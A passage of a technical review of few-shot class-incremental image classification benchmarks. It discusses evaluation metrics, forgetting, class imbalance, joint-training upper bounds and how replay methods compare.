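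The usual backbones are residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers. Tao and colleagues used ResNet18 on all three benchmarks and also used a much shallower network on the two with smaller images. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers*, switched to ResNet20 for CIFAR-100. Several recent papers, including *PKI* (2026), *CD^2* (2026) and *Divide and Conquer* (2026), train ResNet12 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet and use a pre-trained ResNet18 on CUB-200. Others, such as *CASP* (2026), start from a large pre-trained transformer. Even within one comparison, the methods that Tang and colleagues test on CIFAR-100 range from 0.28 million to 45 million weights.

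The benchmarks also do not specify the training schedule. In each few-shot session on CIFAR-100, *PKI* trains for 100 to 200 iterations at a learning rate of 0.25, while *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains for six epochs at 0.02. The damage to old classes depends on the size and number of updates, so it can differ greatly between two papers that follow the same protocol.

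### How much the choice of images and classes matters

Tao and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random draws of the five images and reported the mean. Shi and colleagues did the same and published 95% confidence intervals. On CIFAR-100, the intervals for final session accuracy range from ±0.19 to ±0.49 points across five methods. Single runs vary more than these ten-run means, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points, so a half-point lead from a single draw is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

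The choice of classes matters far more. Most papers reuse Tao and colleagues' division of classes into sessions, but Shi and colleagues also tested their methods on a random one. On CIFAR-100, their own method ended at 49.35% accuracy on the usual division and 44.67% on the random one. On CUB-200, the usual division was harder, with 55.89% against 60.26% on the random one.

A different division can also change which method does better. Joint training ended 1.3 points below a frozen backbone with prototypes on the random division of CUB-200, but 1.8 points above it on the usual division. Shi and colleagues suggest that joint training does well on CUB-200 because its classes are fairly even in size, but that is true of both divisions.

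Ample-data CIL has the same weakness. According to the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020), many CIFAR-100 experiments follow *iCaRL* in using a random class order, which *iCaRL*'s code fixes with the random seed 1993. Using a fixed order makes comparisons between papers fairer, but doesn't test whether a result holds for other orders. Some papers vary the order. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Generative Multi-modal Models for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) averages over three class orders, and *PKI* assigns classes and images at random. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), however, averages five runs with different seeds but keeps the usual division on CIFAR-100.

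### Session accuracy, performance drop and average forgetting

Let the base session be session 0 and the last few-shot session be session $T$, so that $T$ is 8 on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet and 10 on CUB-200. Write $C_j$ for the number of classes that arrive in session $j$. Write $a_{t,j}$ for the accuracy after session $t$ on test images of those classes, when the network chooses among all classes seen so far. If every class has the same number of test images, session accuracy is

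$$A_t=\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{t}C_j\,a_{t,j}}{\sum_{j=0}^{t}C_j}$$

and its average over the whole sequence is

$$\bar A=\frac1{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}A_t$$

Papers call the second quantity average accuracy, average incremental accuracy or aAcc.

Base classes dominate both figures. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, they supply 92% of the test images after the first few-shot session and still 60% after the last. Their share averages 77% over the nine sessions, compared with an average of 70% on CUB-200. Better training in the base session therefore raises a method's average accuracy even if the method handles new classes no better than other methods do.

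Zhang, Song and colleagues define the performance drop (PD) as

$$\text{PD}=A_0-A_T$$

This subtracts accuracy on a test with 100 or 200 classes from accuracy on an easier test with 60 or 100. Tang and colleagues use the same name for the change in accuracy on the classes of one session. For the base classes, written as a loss, that is

$$\text{PD}_{\text{base}}=a_{0,0}-a_{T,0}$$

Only the second version compares the same classes before and after. Dividing either version by the starting accuracy gives a relative drop. Variants of the task have their own measures. In *Hyperbolic Coarse-to-Fine Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), a network learns broad classes first and finer ones later, and the overall forgetting rate combines separate rates for the broad and fine classes.

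Ample-data CIL more often uses average forgetting, which also counts losses on classes from later sessions:

$$F=\frac1T\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le t\le T}a_{t,j}-a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Each term is the network's best accuracy on a session's classes minus its final accuracy on them. Definitions differ in detail. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) weights each session by its number of classes. *Replay-and-Forget-Free Graph Class-Incremental Learning* (2024), which works on graphs instead of images, subtracts the accuracy just after the session from the final accuracy, so forgetting is negative.

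The weighting matters little when all sessions are the same size, but it matters a great deal in FSCIL. Suppose a network loses 5 points on the 60 base classes and 20 points on the classes of each few-shot session except the last. Average forgetting is 18.1 points if each session has equal weight, but 10 if sessions are weighted by their number of classes. Both versions also favour a network that learns little, because a class that never rises above 20% accuracy cannot lose more than 20 points.

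### Splitting the performance drop

Shi and colleagues give separate figures for base and new classes in one experiment, so we can see what makes up PD. They look for a flat minimum in the base session, then let each weight move by at most $b$. With $b=0.01$ on CIFAR-100, the results were as follows:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60 base classes, after the base session | 64.81% |
| All 100 classes, after the last session | 44.58% |
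| 60 base classes, after the last session | 59.73% |
| 40 new classes, after the last session | 21.86% |

PD is $64.81-44.58=20.23$ points, but accuracy on the base classes fell by only 5.08. Write $B_t$ for base accuracy after session $t$ and $N_t$ for accuracy on all the new classes so far. The final session accuracy is $0.6B_T+0.4N_T$, which gives $0.6\times59.73+0.4\times21.86=44.58$, as it should. Since $A_0=B_0$, the drop splits into two parts:

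$$A_0-A_T=0.6\,(B_0-B_T)+0.4\,(B_0-N_T)$$

The base classes contribute $0.6\times5.08=3.05$ points to the drop. The new classes contribute $0.4\times42.95=17.18$ points, because the network is much less accurate on them than it was on the base classes at the start. About 85% of the drop therefore comes from low accuracy on the new classes and 15% from lost accuracy on the base classes. The proportions are nearly the same at all six values of $b$ that Shi and colleagues tried.

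The second part may include some forgetting, since a class from the first few-shot session can lose accuracy during the next seven. Its size also depends on using 64.81% as the standard for new classes, which is high for a test with 100 options. But another result from Shi and colleagues supports the conclusion that most of PD is not forgetting. They trained a reference network on the images from all sessions together, correcting for class imbalance. Although this network had no earlier classes to forget, its accuracy fell 19.90 points, from 65.18% with 60 classes to 45.28% with 100.

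The same split is possible for methods that Tang and colleagues re-ran on miniImageNet. They report session accuracy and accuracy on new classes, and the formula gives base accuracy from these two figures. The last two columns of the next table show the results of this calculation.

| Method | Accuracy after base session | Accuracy after last session | PD | Final accuracy, new classes | Final accuracy, base classes | Base accuracy lost |
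|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promoted | 63.6 | 40.9 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 63.5 | 0.1 |
| CLOM | 72.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 11.6 | 70.1 | 2.0 |
| SAVC | 81.0 | 55.5 | 25.5 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 3.4 |
| NC-FSCIL | 84.2 | 57.9 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 75.5 | 8.7 |
| C-FSCIL | 70.6 | 46.1 | 24.5 | 32.6 | 55.1 | 15.5 |

PD varies by less than four points across these methods, while the loss of base accuracy varies from almost nothing to 15.5 points. CLOM, which adjusts the margin between classes during base training, and C-FSCIL, which trains the backbone to give different classes nearly perpendicular features, have almost the same PD. But C-FSCIL loses nearly eight times as much base accuracy and recognises new classes almost three times as often. Self-promoted has the lowest final accuracy of the 13 existing methods in the comparison, but no method has a smaller PD, partly because it had less accuracy to lose.

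Lost base accuracy accounts for between 0% and 38% of PD in the table. The share is much higher for a network with no protection against forgetting. If base accuracy fell from 65% to zero and the network classified every image from the last five classes correctly but no others, the base classes would account for 39 of the 60 points lost, or 65%. PD is therefore a reasonable sign of catastrophic forgetting in a network with no protection, but a poor way to compare methods that already prevent most of it.

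### Lower base accuracy without any change to the network

Part of the drop in base accuracy comes from adding classes rather than from losing knowledge. With a frozen backbone and fixed prototypes, a base image that was closest to a wrong prototype stays misclassified when new prototypes are added, while one that was closest to the right prototype may now be closer to a new one. Base accuracy can therefore only stay level or fall.

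The accuracy of the frozen network that Shi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 fell from 65.18% to 43.83%, a PD of 21.35 points. Their own method, which updates the backbone, had a slightly lower PD. By this measure, the frozen network forgot more, even though its old weights and prototypes never changed.

*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025), which studies a related problem where new classes arrive without labels, compares networks trained only on the first group of classes with networks trained on the entire dataset. In four comparisons, the networks trained on the entire dataset scored between 3.5 and 6.9 points lower on test images of the first group, for example 82.68% instead of 88.90%. This gives an idea of how much extra classes lower accuracy even when a network does not learn them in sequence.

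The 5.08-point loss in the worked example lies within that range. This does not prove that extra classes caused the whole loss, because the datasets differ, but another result also supports that explanation. When Shi and colleagues raised $b$ from 0.0025 to 0.08, each weight could move 32 times as far, yet the loss of base accuracy stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 points. If changed weights were the main cause, the loss would probably have grown with $b$. This evidence is indirect, because $b$ also changes the base training and the few-shot updates may be too short for the weights to move as far as $b$ allows.

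A cleaner test would have the final network classify base images while choosing only among the 60 base classes. Any accuracy still lost would be due to changes in the weights, and the rest of the drop would be due to competition with new classes. That competition can arise because some new classes resemble old ones, and because training without old images can inflate the scores of new classes in general. Comparison with a jointly trained network would help to separate these two causes. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report such a test.

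### The harmonic mean and generalized accuracy

Some researchers try to correct the dominance of base classes by using the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy:

$$H_t=\frac{2B_tN_t}{B_t+N_t}$$

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is high only if both are high, and it is zero if either is zero. In the worked example it is 32.0%, well below the session accuracy of 44.58%. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) uses a stricter version, the harmonic mean of the accuracies of all individual classes, which is zero if the model classifies no images of any one class correctly.

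Tang and colleagues object that $H_t$ gives base and new classes equal importance regardless of how many there are of each. After the first few-shot session on CIFAR-100, the five new classes together count as much as the 60 base classes. They also object that equal improvements in accuracy can change $H_t$ by different amounts. With base accuracy at 60%, raising new accuracy from 5% to 10% adds 7.9 points to $H_t$, but raising it from 30% to 35% adds only 4.2. The same difference in new accuracy therefore looks larger between weak methods than between good ones.

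Their alternative is generalized accuracy (gAcc), which has an adjustable weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the base classes. If $r$ is the number of base classes divided by the number of classes in a few-shot session, then

$$\text{gAcc}_t(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha r\,a_{t,0}+\sum_{j=1}^{t}a_{t,j}}{\alpha r+t}$$

The ratio $r$ is 12 on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet and 10 on CUB-200. At $\alpha=1$ the formula gives ordinary session accuracy, which is 44.58% for the final network in the worked example. For the same network, it gives 26.07% at $\alpha=1/r$, where every session has equal weight, and 21.86% at $\alpha=0$, where only new classes count.

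To get one number, Tang and colleagues take the area under the curve as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, then average over sessions. The integral has a simple form:

$$\int_0^1\text{gAcc}_t(\alpha)\,d\alpha=B_t-w_t\,(B_t-N_t),\qquad w_t=\frac tr\ln\!\left(1+\frac rt\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of the new classes. After the last session on CIFAR-100, it is 0.61, compared with 0.4 in session accuracy, so the worked example scores 36.6%. Averaged over all nine sessions, the base classes have 59% of the weight, compared with 77% in session accuracy. Like the harmonic mean, gAcc measures how well the network performs after a session, but not whether it has forgotten a class or never learned it.

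### A model that learns nothing

Tang and colleagues show the weakness of the usual measures with a hypothetical model called "Lazy". It correctly classifies 85% of base-class images after every session and misclassifies every image from a new class. On a benchmark with 60 base classes and eight 5-way sessions, its session accuracy falls from 85% to 51% only because each session adds new classes to the test. Its average accuracy is 65.49%.

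They re-ran 14 existing methods, 13 of them on miniImageNet, where the Lazy model has a higher average accuracy than 11 of the 13. Its PD is zero if PD means the accuracy lost on base classes, as it does in Tang and colleagues' argument. Under Zhang, Song and colleagues' definition, its PD is 34 points, worse than all but one of the 13.

The Lazy model does well partly because its assumed base accuracy of 85% is higher than that of any real method. A fairer comparison is between each method and a Lazy version that has the same base accuracy and learns nothing new. The Lazy version's average accuracy is 77% of its base accuracy. Twelve of the 13 methods beat their Lazy versions, but only by 1.0 to 4.3 points, and the other scores below its Lazy version. Learning and forgetting over eight few-shot sessions therefore have a small net effect on average accuracy, which most papers use to rank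 their methods.

L2P, a real method that adapts a large pre-trained network by training small extra inputs called prompts, comes very close to being Lazy. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Generative Multi-modal Models for Class-Incremental Learning* reports that L2P's session accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.22% to 54.89%. A network that kept all its base accuracy and recognised no new classes would end at 60% of 91.22, or 54.73%. L2P's reported harmonic accuracy is 0.00. Its final session accuracy was still higher than that of several methods designed for FSCIL in the same table, none of which ended above 50.14%.

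The Lazy model scores 49.92% on gAcc, below eight of the 13 methods on miniImageNet and above the other five. (The exact integral gives 50.48%; the published values are slightly low, apparently because of a coarse numerical approximation.) Tang and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, a model that forgets all the base classes after the base session but recognises every new class perfectly. It scores 49.86% on gAcc, almost the same as the Lazy model, but only 32.40% on average accuracy.

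Switching from average accuracy to gAcc changed the ranking of real methods less than might be expected from the Lazy example. On each of the three benchmarks, the existing method with the highest average accuracy also had the highest gAcc. On miniImageNet, ALICE, which is designed to learn compact and varied features, rose from fourth to second, and C-FSCIL rose from twelfth to eighth. The other 11 methods kept their relative order. On CIFAR-100, ALICE rose from fifth to second, 0.01 points behind the leader, and a replay method rose from last of 11 to eighth.

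The choice of measure matters more for judging a particular change to a method, because average accuracy can hide a large gain on new classes and a loss on old ones. Tang and colleagues added a small module to a frozen transformer to make its features more useful for new classes. On miniImageNet, average accuracy barely moved, from 68.74% to 68.80%. Accuracy on new classes, averaged over the few-shot sessions, rose from 22.81% to 42.99%, and gAcc rose from 57.87% to 62.20%. The final session figures imply that base accuracy ended at about 72% with the module and 80% without it.

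### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Session accuracy and its average remain the main measures. *CASP*, *CD^2* and *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* (2026) all use them to compare methods. On miniImageNet, the last of these reports leads of at least 3.36 points in the base session and 2.44 points in average accuracy. If both leads are over the same competing method, the better base session could explain the whole lead in average accuracy, because 77% of 3.36 is 2.59. The same could be true on CIFAR-100, where the leads are 3.00 and 2.27 points, and 77% of 3.00 is 2.31. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* also reports training time and adds a test with 80 few-shot sessions on ImageNet, but it still measures accuracy by session and on average.

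PD is still common, and some papers explicitly treat it as a measure of forgetting. *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) reports it alongside session and average accuracy. *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) adds the harmonic mean because ordinary accuracy favours base classes, but still describes PD as the degree of forgetting.

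*Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) likewise uses PD for forgetting and adds the harmonic mean. It also reduces the base session to five classes on CIFAR-100 and ten on CUB-200. If later sessions add all the remaining classes, the base classes carry only 5% of the weight in final session accuracy. PD then barely reflects how much the model forgets them, and its values are not comparable with those from the usual benchmarks.

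*Does Prior Data Matter?* (2025) measures forgetting more directly because it reports average accuracy separately for base and new classes, along with gAcc. It runs eight methods in one codebase with the same main training settings.

When a paper reports only final session accuracy and the harmonic mean, a reader can often work out the base-class and new-class accuracies. With 60 base and 40 new classes, the equations are $A_T=0.6B_T+0.4N_T$ and $H_T=2B_TN_T/(B_T+N_T)$. Substituting $A_T=44.58$ and $H_T=32.0$ from the worked example gives a new-class accuracy of about 22% or about 82%. The second would mean a base accuracy of about 20%, which is implausible for a method that protects its base classes.

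## How standard incremental methods fare on few-shot sessions

In the first benchmark comparison, in 2020, methods designed for ample data seemed almost useless on classes with only five training images each. Later researchers tuned the same methods more carefully and got far better results, but a network with a frozen backbone still outperformed these methods. The researchers also found that joint training, usually treated as the upper bound in such comparisons, can score below that network.

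### The 2020 comparison

On their few-shot benchmarks, Tao and colleagues ran three methods designed for ample data: iCaRL, EEIL and Rebalance (labelled NCM in their tables). iCaRL combines stored images, distillation and the nearest-prototype rule. EEIL also stores images, and it trains the whole network on the sum of a cross-entropy loss and a distillation loss. Rebalance scores each class by the angle between its weight vector and the image's features, so the length of the weight vector doesn't affect the score.

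The comparison left out penalties on weight changes, which were designed for easier tests where the model is told which session each image comes from. It also left out BiC because few-shot classes have too few images to hold any out. BiC needs held-out images to fit a small model that corrects bias in the classifier's scores after training.

On CUB-200, session accuracy developed as follows:

| Method | After the base session | After the first few-shot session | After the last session |
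|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 68.68% | 44.81% | 17.18% |
| Rebalance | 68.68% | 57.12% | 19.87% |
| iCaRL | 68.68% | 52.65% | 21.16% |
| EEIL | 68.68% | 53.63% | 22.11% |
| TOPIC | 68.68% | 62.49% | 26.28% |
| Joint training | 68.68% | 62.43% | 35.60% |

The three methods designed for ample data ended only 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points above plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, accuracy fell from 64.10% to 13.73% for iCaRL, 15.85% for EEIL and 13.54% for Rebalance. TOPIC, the method Tao and colleagues proposed, ended at 29.37%.

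### How TOPIC works

TOPIC aims to keep the backbone's features in place, whereas distillation aims to preserve the network's outputs. TOPIC represents the features with a neural gas, a set of points (nodes) that spread out to cover the regions where features lie, with links between neighbouring nodes.

After the base session, TOPIC fits 400 nodes to the features of the base images. For each feature vector $f$, it ranks the nodes by distance and moves the node at rank $i$, whose position is $m_i$, towards $f$:

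$$m_i \leftarrow m_i+\eta\,e^{-i/\alpha}(f-m_i)$$

Tao and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, so each step down the ranking divides the strength of the pull by about 2.7. TOPIC also links the nearest node to the second nearest and deletes links that go too long without renewal. Finally, for each node $j$, it stores the closest training image, $z_j$, with its label, and the variance of each feature around the node, in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_j$.

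In each few-shot session, TOPIC adds one node per new class and fine-tunes the network on a sum of three losses:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{CE}}+0.5\,\ell_{\text{AL}}+0.005\,\ell_{\text{MML}}$$

The first is the cross-entropy on the new images. The second, the anchor loss, counters forgetting. It passes each stored image through the current backbone and penalises any movement away from the image's node:

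$$\ell_{\text{AL}}=\sum_j\big(\varphi(z_j)-m_j\big)^\top\Lambda_j^{-1}\big(\varphi(z_j)-m_j\big)$$

Dividing by the variance penalizes movement more heavily for features that vary little near the node. A shift of 1 adds a penalty of 4 if the variance is 0.25, but only 0.25 if the variance is 4. Tao and colleagues reason that highly variable features may describe attributes that old and new classes share, so the network should be free to adjust them.

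The min-max loss counters overfitting:

$$\ell_{\text{MML}}=\sum_{(x,y)}d\big(\varphi(x),m_y\big)+\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,\ \xi-d(m_i,m_j)\big)$$

Here $d$ is distance. The first sum pulls each new image towards the node of its own class. The second pushes linked nodes at least $\xi$ apart when one is from a new class and the other is from a different class.

TOPIC therefore keeps 400 real base images, about seven per base class on CIFAR-100, although it uses them only to hold features in place. Tao and colleagues also tried replacing the neural gas nodes with randomly chosen old images and penalising changes in their features. With 400 images, this simpler version reached 28.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 1.1 points below TOPIC. With 50 images or nodes, the difference was 3.2 points. At its usual size, the neural gas accounts for little of TOPIC's 15.6-point lead over iCaRL.

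### The case against distillation

Because of their concern about large learning rates, Tao and colleagues left distillation out of TOPIC. They tested the decision on miniImageNet by training ResNet18 with different combinations of losses:

| Losses added to cross-entropy | Final session accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 18.69% |
| Distillation and min-max | 20.55% |
| Anchor | 21.80% |
| Anchor and min-max (TOPIC) | 24.42% |
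| Anchor, min-max and distillation | 23.49% |

The anchor loss alone scored 3.1 points higher than distillation alone, and adding distillation to TOPIC lowered its score by 0.9 points. However, Tao and colleagues gave the distillation loss a weight of 1 in every run. They argue that distillation and cross-entropy are hard to balance with few images, so testing one weight can't establish that distillation fails at every weight.

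### A network that never adapts

In 2021, two groups found that it was better not to update the backbone after the base session. Zhang, Song and colleagues froze it and used the average features of each new class as its classifier weights, comparing them with image features by angle. Their network ended at 47.68% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.37% for TOPIC. It also started about ten points higher, at 74.55%, so better base training explains part of its lead.

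Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by re-running several methods and tuning each one. The table gives final-session accuracy on a random division of CIFAR-100 into sessions and on the usual division of each benchmark. FSLL is a few-shot method that updates only a few selected weights and keeps them close to their old values.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random division | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | CUB-200 |
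|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone with prototypes | 43.83% | 48.70% | 47.31% | 55.07% |
| FSLL | 42.22% | 46.96% | 43.65% | 51.47% |
| iCaRL | 39.49% | 45.03% | 42.71% | 41.27% |
| Rebalance | 38.35% | 39.22% | 42.19% | 25.30% |
| Joint training | 40.08% | 44.34% | 43.88% | 56.82% |
| cRT | 45.28% | 49.51% | 48.31% | 59.30% |

The frozen network beat FSLL, iCaRL and Rebalance in all four columns. The only sequential method that did better in these experiments was Shi and colleagues' own, which looks for flat minima during base training. It led the frozen network by about one point or less.

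Shi and colleagues conclude that, with so little data, what a network gains on new classes cannot make up for what it loses on base classes. This is partly because session accuracy weights all classes equally. Suppose updating the backbone lowers accuracy on the 60 base classes by five points. After the first few-shot session, the network would need to gain 60 points on the five new classes to offset that loss. After the last session, with 40 new classes, it would need to gain only 7.5. A frozen backbone is therefore very hard to beat early in the sequence, even if updating it would help each new class considerably.

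### Why joint training stops being an upper bound

Joint training is a natural upper bound in ample-data CIL because all classes are trained together, so there are no earlier ones to forget. But in Shi and colleagues' experiments, it finished 3.8 points below the frozen network on the random division of CIFAR-100. Class imbalance is the reason. The 40 new classes supply only 200 of the 30,200 images, so a random batch of 128 contains on average less than one image from all the new classes combined, and an image from any given new class appears about once every 47 batches.

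The imbalance also biases the classifier directly. Let the head add a constant $b_c$ to the score of each class, as classifier heads usually do, and let $n_c$ of the $n$ training images belong to class $c$. At a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to $b_c$ is zero, which means that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_c(x_i)=\frac{n_c}{n}$$

The average probability the network assigns to a class must equal that class's share of the training images, which is 1.66% for a base class and 0.017% for a new one. Suppose an image's features are 50 times as likely in one new class as in one base class. A network that has learned these proportions exactly still gives the base class twice the probability, because the base class has 100 times as many training images, even though the benchmark tests every class equally often.

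*A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), another version of *Does Prior Data Matter?*, reports that the accuracy of a jointly trained ResNet20 fell from 77.5% on the 60 base classes of CIFAR-100 to 48.1% on all 100 classes. This 29.4-point drop involved no forgetting. The model's final accuracy was 78.8% on the base classes, slightly higher than at the start, but 1.9% on the new classes.

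The problem is much milder on CUB-200, where the classes are closer in size. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, joint training reached 40.1% on the new classes of this dataset. Pre-training on ImageNet may also have helped, since the backbone did not have to learn its features from CUB-200 alone.

Shi and colleagues use classifier re-training (cRT) as a fairer upper bound that corrects the class imbalance. It first trains the whole network on all the images, then retrains only the head, with every class appearing equally often. On the random division of CIFAR-100, cRT finished 5.2 points above ordinary joint training but only 1.5 above the frozen network. On the usual divisions of CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, it led the frozen network by one point or less. By this standard, a method with perfect access to old data could hardly improve on a network that never updates its backbone.

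Kim and colleagues found more room for improvement by combining three corrections. One pastes parts of images from rare classes onto images from common ones, which shows the rare classes against more varied backgrounds. Another, balanced softmax, builds the class sizes into the probabilities during training:

$$p_c=\frac{n_c\,e^{s_c}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

The formula then includes the factor of 100 between base and new classes, so the scores $s_c$ do not have to account for it. At test time, the classifier uses the scores without the factor. The third correction changes the optimiser to reduce overfitting on rare classes. When the corrections were added one at a time, pasting raised final accuracy from 48.1% to 50.1%, balanced softmax raised it to 55.5%, and the new optimiser to 55.8%.

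In the main comparison, the full combination ended at 55.3% accuracy, with 70.5% on base classes and 32.5% on new ones. Compared with ordinary joint training, it scored 8.3 points lower on base classes and 30.6 points higher on new ones. None of the eight few-shot methods that Kim and colleagues re-ran finished higher, though SAVC reached 54.7%. Ordinary joint training beat five of the eight, so whether a few-shot method beats it depends on the method and on how well the researchers train both.

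### How much of the 2020 gap was tuning

The results for iCaRL changed the most. On CIFAR-100, Tao and colleagues reported 13.73%, and Shi and colleagues reached 39.49% with the same method but a different division of the classes. On the division that Tao and colleagues used, the re-tuned version reached 45.03%, 31.3 points above the original result and 15.7 above TOPIC. The new network began the few-shot sessions at 72.05% instead of 64.10%, but this cannot explain most of the difference, since it also kept 62% of its starting accuracy, compared with 21% in 2020.

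Shi and colleagues stored only two images per class, so a large memory does not explain it either. They also tested their code on CIFAR-100 with ample training data, where it closely reproduced the published results for iCaRL and Rebalance.

Some methods designed for ample data still do badly on few-shot sessions after careful tuning, and how badly varies greatly between datasets. With tuning, Rebalance's final accuracy rose from 13.54% to 39.22% on CIFAR-100, but only from 19.87% to 25.30% on CUB-200, even though its starting accuracy there was 8.8 points higher than in 2020. It lost 52.1 points on CUB-200 over the ten few-shot sessions, while the frozen network lost 22.1.

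Results for plain fine-tuning vary too. From the same starting accuracy of 68.68% on CUB-200, Tao and colleagues report a final accuracy of 17.18%, and Zhang, Song and colleagues report 8.47% in their main comparison. The 8.71-point difference matches the largest improvement that Tao and colleagues report from tuning learning rates on this dataset, so the lower figure may be Tao and colleagues' result before tuning. In a separate experiment by Zhang, Song and colleagues, fine-tuning ended at 0.53% with a learning rate of 0.1 in the few-shot sessions, ten times the rate that Tao and colleagues used on CUB-200.

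The upper bound reported in 2020 was also low. Joint training on CUB-200 ended at 35.60% accuracy for Tao and colleagues, but at 56.82% for Shi and colleagues and 58.3% for Kim and colleagues. Joint training uses the data from all sessions, so forgetting cannot explain this gap of more than 20 points. The gap must come from how the network was trained, and similar weaknesses in training probably lowered the other results in the 2020 comparison.

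Liu, Gu and colleagues (2022) challenged the verdict on replay in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Entropy-Regularized Data-Free Replay*. They re-implemented iCaRL, Rebalance and DeepInversion, which replays artificial images instead of stored ones, and tuned each as well as they could. All three beat TOPIC by a wide margin. But they also confirmed part of Tao and colleagues' argument. The results were very sensitive to how the cross-entropy and distillation losses were weighted, and a learning rate that suited cross-entropy could make distillation unstable. They add that careless tuning can easily lead to the opposite conclusion about replay.

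Their own method avoids the conflict by removing the distillation loss. Before each session, they train a generator to produce images for which the old network and a helper network give different predictions. An extra term favours images that the old network classifies with low confidence, since these tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. The old network then labels each generated image with its most likely class, and the new network trains on these images and the real new ones with cross-entropy alone. This provides labelled examples of the old classes without storing any photographs, which privacy rules may forbid.

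Later comparisons are still inconsistent, despite better tuning. Kim and colleagues found that five of the eight few-shot methods they examined had used the test set to choose when to stop base training. The methods also differed in the strength of their image augmentation and in the length of base training, which ranged from 100 to 600 epochs. After Kim and colleagues standardised these settings, six of the eight methods changed rank on CIFAR-100, two of them by four places. CEC, proposed by Zhang, Song and colleagues, had a published final accuracy of 49.14% but reached only 39.7% in the standardised comparison, although both groups used ResNet20.

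### Replay results from 2026

*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (October 2026) includes four simple reference runs on CIFAR-100, all using ResNet18 and the usual division into sessions.

| Training in the few-shot sessions | After the base session | After the last session |
|---|---|---|
| New images only | 81.42% | 1.00% |
| New images and five stored images per old class | 81.05% | 44.99% |
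| All images so far | 81.42% | 50.50% |
| All images so far, with a frozen backbone | 84.00% | 53.00% |

Without replay, accuracy fell to 51.40% after the first few-shot session. Five of the 65 classes in that test were new, so base accuracy was between 47.4%, if the network classified every test image from the new classes correctly, and 55.7%, if it got all of them wrong. Training on 25 images therefore lowered base accuracy by between 26 and 34 points.

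Forgetting earlier classes does not fully explain the final accuracy of 1.00%. A network that recognised only the five newest classes, but recognised them perfectly, would score 5%. A network that gave the same answer to every image would score 1.00% on 100 equally common classes and 1.05% on 95, which matches the result after the previous session. By the end, fine-tuning had apparently stopped producing a usable classifier even for the images it had just trained on.

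Storing five images per class prevented most of this collapse, recovering 44 of the 49.5 points between no replay and full replay with only 500 images in memory at the end. Full replay has far more base images but the same imbalance as joint training, which probably limits its advantage.

The frozen version of full replay trained only a small two-layer network on top of the backbone. It finished 2.5 points ahead of the version that updated everything, but only because it started 2.6 points ahead. The frozen version dropped 31.0 points and the other dropped 30.9, so updating the backbone caused no visible extra loss when all old images were available.

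In this comparison too, full replay scored lower than six of the ten published few-shot methods that the paper re-ran, and lower than the paper's own method, which stores no images. The best of the ten was Liu and colleagues' replay with generated images, at 56.60%. This result is strong evidence against the 2020 conclusion about replay, though the method took 486 minutes to train, compared with 16 for full replay. It may do better than replay with real images because its generator favors images that the network is uncertain about. Liu and colleagues found that networks are less certain about few-shot classes than about base classes, so the generator may produce more images that resemble the few-shot classes and partly correct the imbalance.

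### Other differences between ample-data and few-shot benchmarks

Differences between a method's results on ample-data and few-shot benchmarks cannot safely be attributed to the number of images. On ample-data CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues (2022) measured 37.83% for iCaRL and 49.78% for joint training, a gap of 12 points. On few-shot CIFAR-100, Shi and colleagues measured 45.03% for iCaRL and 44.34% for joint training. Judged by the gap to joint training, iCaRL would seem to cope better with few images than with many.

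That conclusion would be unsafe because the benchmarks differ in other ways. In the few-shot benchmark, the network learns 60 of the 100 classes together before the first update, compared with ten in the ample-data benchmark. The two groups also used different networks and training schedules. Class imbalance hurts joint training in the few-shot benchmark, so any method looks better by comparison. When compared with cRT instead, iCaRL is 4.5 points behind.

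The results for fine-tuning without protection don't show which setting causes more forgetting either. Accuracy ended at 7.71% in the ample-data experiment, where a network that knew only the latest session's classes could score at most 10%. On few-shot CIFAR-100, where the corresponding limit is 5%, Zhang, Song and colleagues report 2.65%. In both cases the network may have forgotten the old classes completely, and accuracy on those classes cannot fall below zero, so any further difference between the settings would not appear. The figures do suggest that the network learned the latest classes better when it had more images of them.

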